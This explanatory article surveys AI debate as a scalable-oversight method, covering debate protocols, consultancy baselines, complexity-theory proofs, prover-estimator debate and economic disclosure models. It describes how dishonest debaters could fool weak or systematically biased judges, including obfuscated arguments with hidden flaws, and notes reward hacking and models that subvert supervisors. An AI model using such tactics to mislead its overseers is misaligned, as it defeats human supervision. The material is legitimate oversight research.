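# Does AI debate need a knowledgeable debater, a human judge or outside sources?

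## How AI debate works and whose knowledge it relies on

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever oversees them. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and decides which answer is right. Developers can then train the systems by rewarding the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate*.

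AI debate works only if a participant knows the relevant facts and can present them to the judge. Often no one does, because a model's training data stop at some date and two copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge. Developers can bring in a better-informed debater, have a human judge the debate, or let the debaters search for outside sources, and each of these fixes a different problem.

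### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Irving and colleagues describe how people lose this ability as tasks get harder. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. On still harder tasks, people cannot judge the output even when they see it, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too complicated.

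*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor give accurate feedback to a more capable system. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell which draft is better without an AI's help.

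### The protocol of 2018

In the original game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each debater is trained to maximise its own chance of winning.

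The paper illustrates debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob would win at this point because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, rather than listing every consideration for and against each place. The judge treats that line as evidence about all the lines they left out.

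Everything hangs on one claim, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter for each setting: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Where it holds, a debater does best by telling the truth, because an opponent will expose anything else. (The paper also contains a theorem from complexity theory about how far a limited judge could reach under perfect play.)

The proposal allows the debaters to give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Later experimenters have usually assigned them opposite answers instead, one right and one wrong. The proposal also lets a debater say that it does not know, and the judge should reward this if the debater can show that its ignorance is justified. The debaters must be roughly equal in strength, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. The easy way to match them is to have one model play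 both parts, but then both debaters have learned the same facts and have the same gaps in their knowledge.

Debaters also cannot usefully argue about every question. For example, two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin. Debaters may reveal parts of something the judge has not seen, such as a region of a huge image or a passage of a web page, but only if they cannot fake what they reveal.

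*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a judge's verdict becomes a reward. RLAIF is the variant of RLHF in which an AI model does the scoring. One model plays both debaters. As Alice it solves a mathematics problem, and as Bob it criticises the solution. The judge is a weaker model that stays unchanged throughout training. It reads both sides and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The researchers use an answer key only to measure progress. The debaters learn from the judge's votes, so the judge's systematic errors become part of the training too.

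### What researchers compare debate with

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little by itself, so researchers compare it with the same judge's accuracy in other conditions. These conditions differ mainly in who picks the answer that an AI defends.

| Condition | Who argues | Who picks the answer to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Nobody; the judge answers alone | No one |
| Consultancy | One AI | The experimenter, with a 50% chance of the wrong answer |
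| Open consultancy | One AI | The AI |
| Debate with assigned sides | Two AIs | The experimenter; one side is right, the other wrong |
| Open debate | Two AIs | One AI picks; its opponent must take the other answer |
| Proposer-critic debate | Two AIs | The proposer gives an answer; the critic agrees or disagrees |

In direct answering, the simplest test, the judge answers alone. If the judge does as well this way as with a debate, the arguments added nothing. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the judge hears from one expert it cannot trust and no opponent contradicts that expert. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added open debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They also remarked that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

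A hypothetical example shows how weak a baseline consultancy is. The AI, left to itself, would answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge, who cannot tell a good argument from a bad one, believes whatever the consultant writes. In consultancy the judge scores 50, because the experimenter chooses the AI's answers at random. In open consultancy, where the AI chooses its own answers, the same judge scores 90. If hearing both sides lets this judge score 60 in a debate, debate beats consultancy by 10 points but trails open consultancy by 30. A paper that reported only the first comparison would wrongly suggest that debate is the better way to use this AI.

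Roger (2024) made this objection in *Open consultancy* and asked researchers to use the open version as their baseline. His argument applies even to an AI that is trying to subvert its supervisors. Let *c* be how convincing the judge would find the best case for the correct answer, and *w* the same for the wrong answer. If training rewards the consultant for being as convincing as possible, and the consultant knows both values, it will pick the correct answer whenever *c* is greater than *w*.

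In one of Roger's toy cases, an expert must back its answer with quotations from a large collection, but the judge reads only Spanish and the expert does not know this. In a debate, the judge can do little better than guess, because hardly any of the quotations are in Spanish. An open consultant still argues for the correct answer, because the judge might be able to read the quotation. Roger takes the consultant's choice as the final answer, so the answer is correct even though the judge could not check it.

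In a reply to the post, a researcher who had worked on the original consultancy experiments defends the even odds because they make it easier to see what the exchange itself contributes. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything. The researcher adds that open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the debaters also choose their answers. Another commenter doubts that *c* exceeds *w* when there is no opponent. A lone consultant can give a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, and a non-expert may well accept it, whereas an opponent would attack the faulty step.

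Comparing debate with forced consultancy can show what an opponent adds to an argument, but not that debate is a better use of a knowledgeable AI than asking the AI what it thinks.

### Scoring a judge who says yes or no

When experimenters assign one right and one wrong answer, accuracy is easy to interpret because a judge who guesses scores 50%. In proposer-critic debate, the judge decides whether a single answer is correct, and accuracy can mislead. If a proposer gets 80 of 100 problems right, a judge who always says "correct" is 80% accurate but catches none of the 20 errors.

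For this reason Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the judge's two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 for a verdict is 2R / (2R + M), where R is the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly and M is the number of times the judge gave it wrongly or failed to give it when it was due.

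If 80 of 100 answers are right, a judge who always says "correct" is 80% accurate. The F1 for "correct" is 160/180, or 0.89, and the F1 for "incorrect" is 0, so their average, macro-F1, is 0.44. A judge who accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones is also 80% accurate, but the F1 for "correct" is 128/148, or 0.86, the F1 for "incorrect" is 32/52, or 0.62, and macro-F1 is 0.74. If developers trained a model on the first judge's verdicts, they would reward every wrong answer the model gave.

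### Information gaps and capability gaps

Debate is meant for supervising AI systems far more capable than their supervisors. To test it before such systems exist, experimenters have to create a gap between the debaters and the judge, which they do in two ways. Irving and colleagues suggested one of them in 2018, which is to use debaters who know more than the judge instead of debaters who think better.

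In a debate with an information gap, the debaters have a text or facts that the judge lacks. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines a form in which both debaters read a source text and argue for opposite answers, while the judge sees only the debate transcript. Michael and colleagues used questions about fictional short stories, so that no judge could answer from general knowledge.

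In a capability gap, the debaters and the judge see the same material, but the debaters reason better or remember more. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, give their debaters no private text. A strong model argues both sides, and non-expert people or weaker models judge the debate.

Hiding a text from the judge leaves the judge's reasoning intact, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, whereas the future gap between people and AI will probably include much more than missing information. Using a weaker model as the judge may capture more of that gap, but the model may also be too weak to follow the arguments, which would make its verdicts noisy. A fact that a debater remembers from training is hard to classify. It counts as a difference in capability because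 nobody has hidden anything, but the judge still lacks the fact, and the debater has no text to quote from.

"Debate" can also refer to what is better named multi-agent discussion, in which several models exchange answers over some rounds and settle on one by agreement or majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this from debate before a judge. Multi-agent discussion is meant to improve the models' own answers, and no weaker party has to decide whom to believe.

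### Three questions, and a drug trial

For any debate about a matter of fact one can ask:

1. Does any debater know the fact?
2. Can that debater show it in the transcript, as evidence and not just as an assertion?
3. Can the judge check what the debater shows?

A better-informed debater changes the answer to the first question only. Searching can change the first and the second, and also the third if the judge can open the sources. A human judge bears on the third. (A human who already knew the fact would not need the debate.)

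In an invented example, a journal publishes a trial of a heart-failure drug in August 2026, after the training cutoffs of both debaters and the judge. In the trial, 212 of the 1,500 patients on the drug were admitted to hospital, compared with 219 of the 1,500 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier trial with 300 patients, which is in the training data of all three models, had found 30% fewer admissions with the drug. The debate is about whether the drug reduced hospital admissions in the August trial. Alice must argue that it did and Bob that it did not, which is the right answer.

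Suppose neither debater knows the result. The judge reads Alice's account of the earlier trial and of how the drug works, and then Bob's warning that effects in small trials often shrink in larger ones. All of this may be true, but none of it is about the August trial. A sensible judge might well side with Alice. Alice could also make up a figure. Bob has never seen the real one, so he could only call hers unsupported, which makes lying easier than refuting a lie. Honest debaters would both say that they do not know, but a judge who must choose between yes and no cannot give that answer.

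If only Bob has the published paper, he might write that the counts were 212 and 219, and Alice might reply that they were 160 and 219. If Bob can only assert his figures, the judge has no reason to prefer either set. If he can quote the paper, and a program confirms that the quoted words appear in it, the judge has some evidence. It also matters which debater has the paper. If only Alice had it, she could quote a real sentence about a subgroup of younger patients who did better on the drug, and Bob would not know that the main result went the other way.

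That trick is harder when both debaters have the paper. Alice quotes the subgroup, Bob quotes the overall counts, and the judge reads two genuine passages that point in opposite directions. The judge must then decide whether the result for all 3,000 patients should outweigh a favourable result in some of them. Bob can explain why it should, but the judge has to be able to follow the explanation. If both debaters only remember the paper, their shared knowledge helps less. Alice can still misstate the counts, and when Bob corrects her, the judge again has only her word against his.

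In the last case, neither debater knows the result, but both can search. Bob might find the August paper and quote a passage with its title and date, while Alice quotes a passage from the earlier trial. A judge who notices the dates can see which passage answers the question, and one who can open the paper can check that Bob has not cut a sentence short. But the search may miss the new paper. Alice then quotes the earlier trial accurately and cites it properly, Bob finds no evidence to counter it, and the judge reads a well-documented case for the wrong answer.

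## What complexity theory requires of the honest debater and the judge

The debate about the August trial goes wrong because a fact is missing. The 2018 theorem instead covers questions that contain everything needed to answer them, where the only obstacle is the amount of work. One example from Irving and colleagues is counting the primes below some enormous number. Anyone can check whether a single number is prime, but there are far too many numbers to check.

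### From an enormous count to a single check

A small example shows how a debate gets around this. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says there are seven. She must split her total into a figure for the numbers below 8 and another for the numbers from 8 to 15. The true figures are four and two, so at least one of hers must be false. If she says four and three, Bob challenges the three. Alice then has to divide it between 8–11 and 12–15, which contain one prime each, and she says one and two. Bob challenges the two. She claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15, Bob challenges the second claim, and she has to say which of 14 and 15 is prime. She picks 15. Alice loses when the judge divides 15 by 3, having only had to check some additions before that.

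There are about 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ to check for primes, but the same game takes only 100 splits. If Alice had given the right total, she could have given the right figures at every split, and Bob would have had no false figure to point to. So she does best by giving the right total at the start.

For the general theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, *H* can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI, Alice, can give it a solution to check, it can answer the questions in NP. If a second AI, Bob, can reply, *H* can settle statements of the form "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1", where *q* is the question, *x* is Alice's move, *y* is Bob's, and an output of 1 means that Alice wins.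 Every extra move adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of moves can grow as a power of the question's length, these statements cover all of PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It is a textbook result that every PSPACE question has this form, so the proof takes only a couple of lines.

The theorem assumes that Bob knows at each split which half contains the false figure, so in the game with 10³⁰ numbers he has to count the primes himself. The proof allows for this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge is right about 15. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2019 argument by Irving and Amanda Askell that debate helps only judges who already have some minimum ability. The same document notes that adding cross-examination extends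 the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. This helps only if the debaters are able to solve those harder problems.

Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and do not expect any trainable model to reach all of PSPACE. They infer from it that the debaters' ability, rather than the judge's, could in principle limit what debate can do.

### How little the judge has to read

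The theorem leaves open how much of the exchange the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits the judge must read, from the input and transcript together, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. The length of the transcript, which can be enormous, does not count.

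Suppose a circuit, a network of simple logic gates with two inputs each, computes the answer. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then gives the number of one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. (If Alice's own figures contradict her answer, he points to the last gate.) In a circuit of *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. The gate's number takes log₂(*s*) bits, and the other three are the value Alice gave for the gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, slightly more than a million, that is 23 bits.

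The judge cannot do much better than that. If every one of *n* input bits can affect the answer, the judge must be able to read any of them. A judge who reads *k* bits can look at fewer than 2ᵏ different positions across all possible readings, so the judge must read at least about log₂(*n*) bits. Choosing at random where to look lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then show that the questions a debate can settle with a number of queries proportional to log(*n*) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint for each length of input. In their method, Alice also writes out the judge's own calculation, so that Bob can point to a bad step in it. They say that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum, since log₂ of a million is about 20, and the bound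 rises to 63 if the judge's calculation needs *n*³ gates. A person could still read 63 bits in a minute or two.

These debaters are again all-powerful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the judge's share stays this small when the debaters have limits too.

### A flaw that the honest debater cannot find

When the debaters do have limits, a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it, and the honest debater may be able to tell that the conclusion is false but not find the flaw. Beth Barnes, who had been working on debate with Paul Christiano, described this in 2020, and researchers call it the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the major obstacle to provably correct debate.

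Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice splits the range of possible factors in half and says that neither half contains one. Bob knows that one half must. But to pick the right half at every split, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. If he guesses, he needs to be right about 1,000 times in a row, so he will almost certainly lose even though he knows that Alice is wrong.

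In this case Bob could drop her argument and show the judge his test. He can't do this when his belief that the claim is false comes from long experience with similar claims, or from a pattern in his training data that he cannot put into words. Alice may not know where the flaw is either. She only needs an argument whose flaw nobody can find, so lying is easier than refuting the lie.

### What a debater with limits can do

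Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras made a first attempt at this problem in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which both debaters run in polynomial time and the judge does far less work than either. It suits questions that come with a procedure the debaters can carry out in full, including any steps that call for human judgement. Alice writes out the whole run. Bob carries out the procedure too and points to the first step where her run differs from his, and the judge checks only that step. Bob never has to search for a hidden flaw because he can compare the two runs.

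But somebody has to be able to carry out the whole procedure. If a claim rests on 99 sub-claims, each of which rests on 99 more, and so on for four levels, there are about 96 million claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate would cut the number of human judgements to one, but the protocol's running time would still grow with the size of the whole tree of claims.

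The same three researchers proposed a second protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true, rather than having to say which is false. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong, and they argue about that sub-claim next. If one of 100 sub-claims is flawed and nobody can find it, Bob can give each a 99% probability of being true. Alice can't show that he is wrong about any of them, because she can't find the flaw either.

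This works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions do not change when the probabilities of their sub-claims change slightly. An argument that needs all 100 of its sub-claims to be true is not stable. Its conclusion holds if every sub-claim has a probability of 100%, but may well be false if each has a probability of 99%, and neither debater can tell these two cases apart.

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, state the condition precisely and build a simpler protocol on it. In their example, Alice's claim counts as true if a majority of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it. She says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet that test, so at least 17 of her 66 fail it. Bob can pick a paper from her list at random and have about a one in four chance of finding a bad one, without knowing in advance which are bad. If Alice had said that 50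 papers support her, a single bad one could overturn the result, and Bob's chance of finding it would be only one in 50.

They measure this fragility with a quantity from computer science called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of answers whose reversal would flip the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. For 66 papers out of 99, a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. For 50 papers out of 99, ρ is 50, and for an argument that needs all *n* of its sub-claims, ρ is *n*.

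The rules set a ceiling on ρ. If Alice's argument exceeds it, Bob says so and she loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and Alice must defend it in the same way, until they reach a claim a person can judge directly. If she was wrong at the start, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where *d* is the number of levels. With a ceiling of 4 and three levels, that is at least one in 64. Running the debate about 290 times would catch her with 99% probability, whereas checking every claim at the bottom would take 970,299 judgements.

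An honest Alice whose claim rests on 50 papers out of 99 also loses, unless she can find a sturdier argument for it. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, because an argument that depends on every one of its pieces should arouse suspicion when each piece is a matter of fuzzy human judgement. They also prove that better rules would not help much. If a protocol can use only human judgements, and no information about how people reach them, the number of judgements it needs grows in proportion to ρᵈ.

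Their protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate by making honesty each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on what Alice does.

### What Alice has to know

Bob's task has become much easier than it was in 2018. He must understand how the argument fits together, but he need not know which part is false. Alice's task has not become easier, because the theorem that an honest Alice wins requires her to answer correctly every sub-claim she puts forward. In forum comments on prover-estimator debate, Irving lists the same requirement and explains that without it, one could make almost any problem look stable by rewriting it in a form that nobody can solve.

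He also says that the proofs need some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". If the debaters are the same model or similar ones, and Bob can see Alice's context or her reasoning, she should not be able to hide anything from him. This does not hold if she is much stronger than Bob or very different from him. The guarantee therefore does not cover a debate between a model that has read the August paper and one that has not, and working out what the opponent adds in that case requires models of private information.

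The proofs leave the last step to an oracle, a box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, asking the oracle represents asking a person to judge one particular question. Mathematically, it could equally represent looking up a fact in a database. Li and colleagues let both the debaters and the judge consult the oracle, so they all have access to whatever facts it holds.

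If everyone could open the patient records of the August trial, Alice and Bob could settle the number of admissions the way they settled the number of primes. Alice says that 160 of the 1,500 patients on the drug went to hospital. Bob, who has counted 212, has her split the list in half and chooses which half to dispute. After at most 11 splits they are arguing about one patient, and the judge opens that patient's record. Without the records, Bob does not know which half to choose, and the game ends at a patient nobody present knows anything about. The proofs let a judge check an enormous amount of material with little work, but they still require someone to supply that material.

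### Judges who make the same mistake every time

People also give wrong answers. The theory can tolerate some of these, under an assumption that Hilton and Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes as "not too many errors in unknown places".

The example of the 99 papers shows how stability helps. Suppose only 47 of them support Alice's claim, but the judge mistakenly accepts five others. A simple majority vote would favour Alice by 52 to 47. If ρ is capped at 4, she needs at least 66 papers, so she still loses. But suppose the judge trusts anything from a famous laboratory, and 19 bad papers come from such laboratories. Alice then has the 66 papers she needs, and Bob can do nothing about it within the rules. Running the debate 290 times does not help, because the judge makes the same mistake each time.

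Irving divides the problem into two questions. The first is whether asking people every question in the enormous tree of sub-claims, without a debate to pick a path through it, would still give a safe answer despite their mistakes. The second is whether training by debate leads to the same result. Systematic bias can make the answer unsafe even if debate training would reproduce it. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 theoretical paper by Voudouris and co-authors, which shows that such errors could let dishonest debaters win and suggests juries of varied judges as a possible remedy. A jury helps only if its members do not all share the bias, and only experiments with people can establish how often real judges err.

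Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to turn the theory into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. They conclude that training would reward the behaviour the developers want, given four things: debate itself, a guarantee that the model explores enough strategies during training, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Prover-estimator debate, which appeared a month later, goes some way towards solving the problem of obfuscated arguments, but only for stable arguments. The requirement for good human input repeats the assumption about the oracle. It has to cover knowledge as well as good judgement, because a careful and unbiased person who has not seen the August paper cannot give good input on its findings.

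People disagree about whether anyone could meet such conditions for systems much more intelligent than humans. In August 2026 Irving, by then chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that such systems could destroy humanity. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), a record of the debate published on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky opened by saying that he expected aligning such systems to be beyond current human institutions, or any institutions much like them. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

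Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a theorem cannot settle it. Some organisation would have to keep the debaters evenly matched and notice when its judges share a blind spot. In his forum comments, Irving treats these as research problems. He wants more experiments with human participants and more datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, because he thinks most experiments since the original work have been too weak to detect the problem. But he also gives an example that supports Yudkowsky's side. Many organisations plan to use scalable oversight on safety research done by AI, where the judge must decide whether a new safety scheme works, and Irving remarks that people love to be optimistic about that.

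## What models of information say a second debater adds

In the proofs behind debate, Bob can see whatever Alice sees. Since the 1980s, economists have studied the opposite case, in which each party to a dispute may hold evidence that the other party and the decision-maker lack. Like debaters, the parties in these models want to win whatever the truth is. The outcome depends on what evidence they hold, whether they can prove what they say, and how much the decision-maker knows about the parties, but not on how eloquent they are.

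### Reading a party's silence

One informed debater can be enough. Suppose only Alice speaks, and the judge knows she has the table of hospital admissions from the August trial. If the table favoured the drug, she would show it. So if she talks about younger patients instead, the judge can conclude that the table does not favour the drug.

The inference is weaker if the judge is unsure whether Alice has the table. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug worked and a 50% chance that Alice has the table, which she shows only if it helps her. When she doesn't show it, the probability that the drug worked is one in three. A shrewd judge therefore rules against her, and is right 75% of the time overall. A naive judge, who ignores her silence and guesses at random when she doesn't show the table, is right 62.5% of the time.

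A second debater, Bob, also has the table half the time and shows it whenever it helps him. With Bob in the debate, the naive judge is right 75% of the time, because whichever debater the table favours will show it if they have it. The shrewd judge stays at 75%, so Bob only makes up for the naive judge's lack of shrewdness.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, reach similar conclusions in a general model where the parties give a decision-maker verifiable information. A sophisticated decision-maker who is well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition between them to decide well. For other decision-makers, competition isn't always enough. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for sophistication and prior knowledge. This is encouraging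 for AI debate, where one debater's win is the other's loss, provided the debaters have verifiable information.

The example also shows how a judge could benefit from a better-informed debater. Suppose Bob has the table 90% of the time and Alice still has it half the time. If nobody shows it, that is most likely because it would have hurt Bob. Ruling for Alice is then right five times out of six, and a judge who follows this rule is right 95% of the time overall. A judge who tosses a coin whenever both are silent is right 85% of the time. So Bob's extra knowledge helps either judge, but it helps more if the judge knows that Bob is better informed.

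Debaters may be able to prove only a little of what they know. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) study informed parties who speak in turn to an uninformed decision-maker. They look for rules that let the decision-maker infer the full truth while knowing very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If the decision-maker knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict, the speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little for such rules to work. Lipman and Seppi's *Partial Provability in Communication Games* gives lobbying, political debates and trials as examples of the setting.

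A simple rule for the August trial would be to accept Alice's figure unless Bob can prove it false. Alice says that 160 patients on the drug went to hospital. Bob cannot prove that the number was 212, but he has one page that lists 200 of them, which disproves her claim. He could not disprove a claim of 205, but 205 against 219 would not show that the drug worked either. Bob only needs to be able to disprove the false claims that would change the verdict. He still needs that page, and the judge must be able to tell that it is real.

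Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that an additional informed party can leave a decision-maker worse off if disclosing verifiable information is burdensome. Roughly, when two people start with different beliefs, each expects more evidence to move the other toward their own view. A party who expects the decision-maker to learn from someone else therefore has less reason to disclose. In a debate with a word limit, quoting a table uses up words, and searching for it may use up a budget too. If concealing or falsifying information is the burdensome part, one party's openness can instead encourage the other's.

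### Talk that anyone could produce

Suppose that the debaters have no documents and can say whatever they like, which economists call cheap talk. Alice and Bob can each say the same things whether or not the drug worked, and each cares only about the verdict. They therefore face the same contest in both cases, and Alice is equally likely to win it, so the verdict gives no information about whether the drug worked.

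Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, give a formal result along these lines. Their judge sees each debater's initial answer and reasoning before the debate starts. Let R₀ be the lowest error rate the judge could reach from that material alone. The judge can always get R₀ by ignoring the debate. In the worst equilibrium the debaters' messages have no connection with the truth beyond what the initial answers already revealed, so the judge cannot do better than R₀ either. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on alone, and economists call this sort a babbling equilibrium.)

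The result assumes that the judge weighs all the evidence perfectly and that nobody can check the debaters' claims, so it does not cover a debate in which a program verifies quotations. Chen and colleagues propose that the debaters collaborate instead, and they prove that this lowers the error whenever the messages carry new information. But the proof assumes that the collaborating debaters aim to inform the judge, and a supervisor who could rely on that would have much less need for a debate.

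Information theory limits what any discussion can reveal. Let *Y* be the true answer, *M* some data, and *Z* anything worked out from *M* alone. The data-processing inequality is I(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ I(*Y*; *M*), where I, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Chen and colleagues apply it to multi-agent discussion that aims at consensus. In their case, *M* is everything the agents said and *Z* is the part they agreed on, so discarding the disagreements can lose information about the true answer but cannot add any.

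The inequality applies to debate before a judge if *M* is everything the debaters know and *Z* is the transcript. If neither debater has seen the August trial, the transcript cannot contain its result, however many rounds they argue. A search avoids this limit because it adds to *M*. The inequality still allows a judge to learn what the debaters already knew.

This measure also ignores how hard the answer is to work out. Whether a 600-digit number is prime follows from its digits, so anyone who can read the number counts as already having all the information about whether it is prime. A judge who cannot do the calculation may still learn a lot from a debater who writes down two factors. The limit on talk is serious for the August trial but hardly matters for the primes.

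### Agents that count one another's answers

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that talk adds nothing on average in a model of multi-agent discussion without a judge. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and is more likely to give answers with larger weights. After each round, each agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

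If five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, each has a 60% probability of being right. On average, three give the right answer and two give the wrong one, which raises the weights to 9 and 6, still 60%. If four agents are right, the probability rises to 67%, and if only two are right, it falls to 53%. Over all the possible rounds, the rises and falls cancel out. The probability is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The proof requires that the agents each agent listens to are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, which is true here because they all start alike.

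Voting does help these agents. If the five vote without talking, the majority is right 68% of the time. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern on seven benchmarks. A single copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 72%. Five copies averaged 77% with a vote before any discussion and 74% with the best form of discussion. For another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 62%, 72% and 70%.

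However, the agents in the proof only count answers and ignore the reasons for them. An agent that can spot a bad argument should move towards the truth more often than away from it, so its probability of being right would no longer be a martingale. Choi and colleagues estimated how much this tendency could help by letting any agent that reached the right answer keep it, which required an answer key. On formal logic, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50% to 68%.

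The real agents did not always behave like the ones in the proof. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99%, but three rounds of discussion scored only 67%, below the 81% of a single agent. Discussion that pushed answers in no particular direction should not have lowered accuracy that much. In any case, a theorem about agents that copy popular answers cannot show whether a judge learns anything from two opposed arguments.

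### Finding out which side has more evidence

Real debaters can usually prove some things and not others. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) model this by giving each debater a set of arguments that the judge can verify. The facts determine which arguments each debater has. The judge announces in advance a rule for picking the winner, and Heckett and Conitzer study how often the wrong side wins when both debaters play as well as they can under that rule.

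In their running example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have gone with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite biases know every past case. Of the 40 increases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but the politician does not know which economist has the 32 and can check only eight cases. Asking each economist for four examples is not enough, since both can supply them. But the politician could announce a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that fit, even though the number of letters has nothing to do with wages.

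When the debaters cannot see each other's evidence, the judge can publish a random ranking of every possible argument and let the higher-ranked argument win. Each debater then presents its highest-ranked argument. If an argument is a single example, the economist with only eight examples wins 8 times in 40, or 20% of the time. If an argument is a set of four examples, that economist has 70 possible sets and the other has 35,960, so the wrong economist wins only about 0.2% of the time, and the politician still checks only eight cases.

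The judge can do better if each debater knows which arguments the other has. Suppose the wrong side has 3 arguments and the right side has 30. For each of the 90 possible pairings, the judge tosses a coin in advance and publishes which argument wins. Each of the right side's arguments has a 1/8 chance of beating all three opposing ones, but to choose one that does, the right side has to know which three it must beat. The chance that none of the 30 does is (7/8)³⁰, or about 2%, whereas a random ranking of all the arguments would pick the wrong side 3 times in 33, or 9%. With 300 arguments against 3, the ranking still errs about 1% of the time, while the coin-toss method almost never fails.

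Heckett and Conitzer prove a general version of this contrast. Their result depends on the ratio of the fewest arguments the right side ever has to the most the wrong side ever has. With common knowledge, the lowest achievable error falls faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in that ratio. With private information, it falls only as the reciprocal of the ratio, and they construct a game in which no rule does better. The difference is a reason to let both debaters see whatever either finds.

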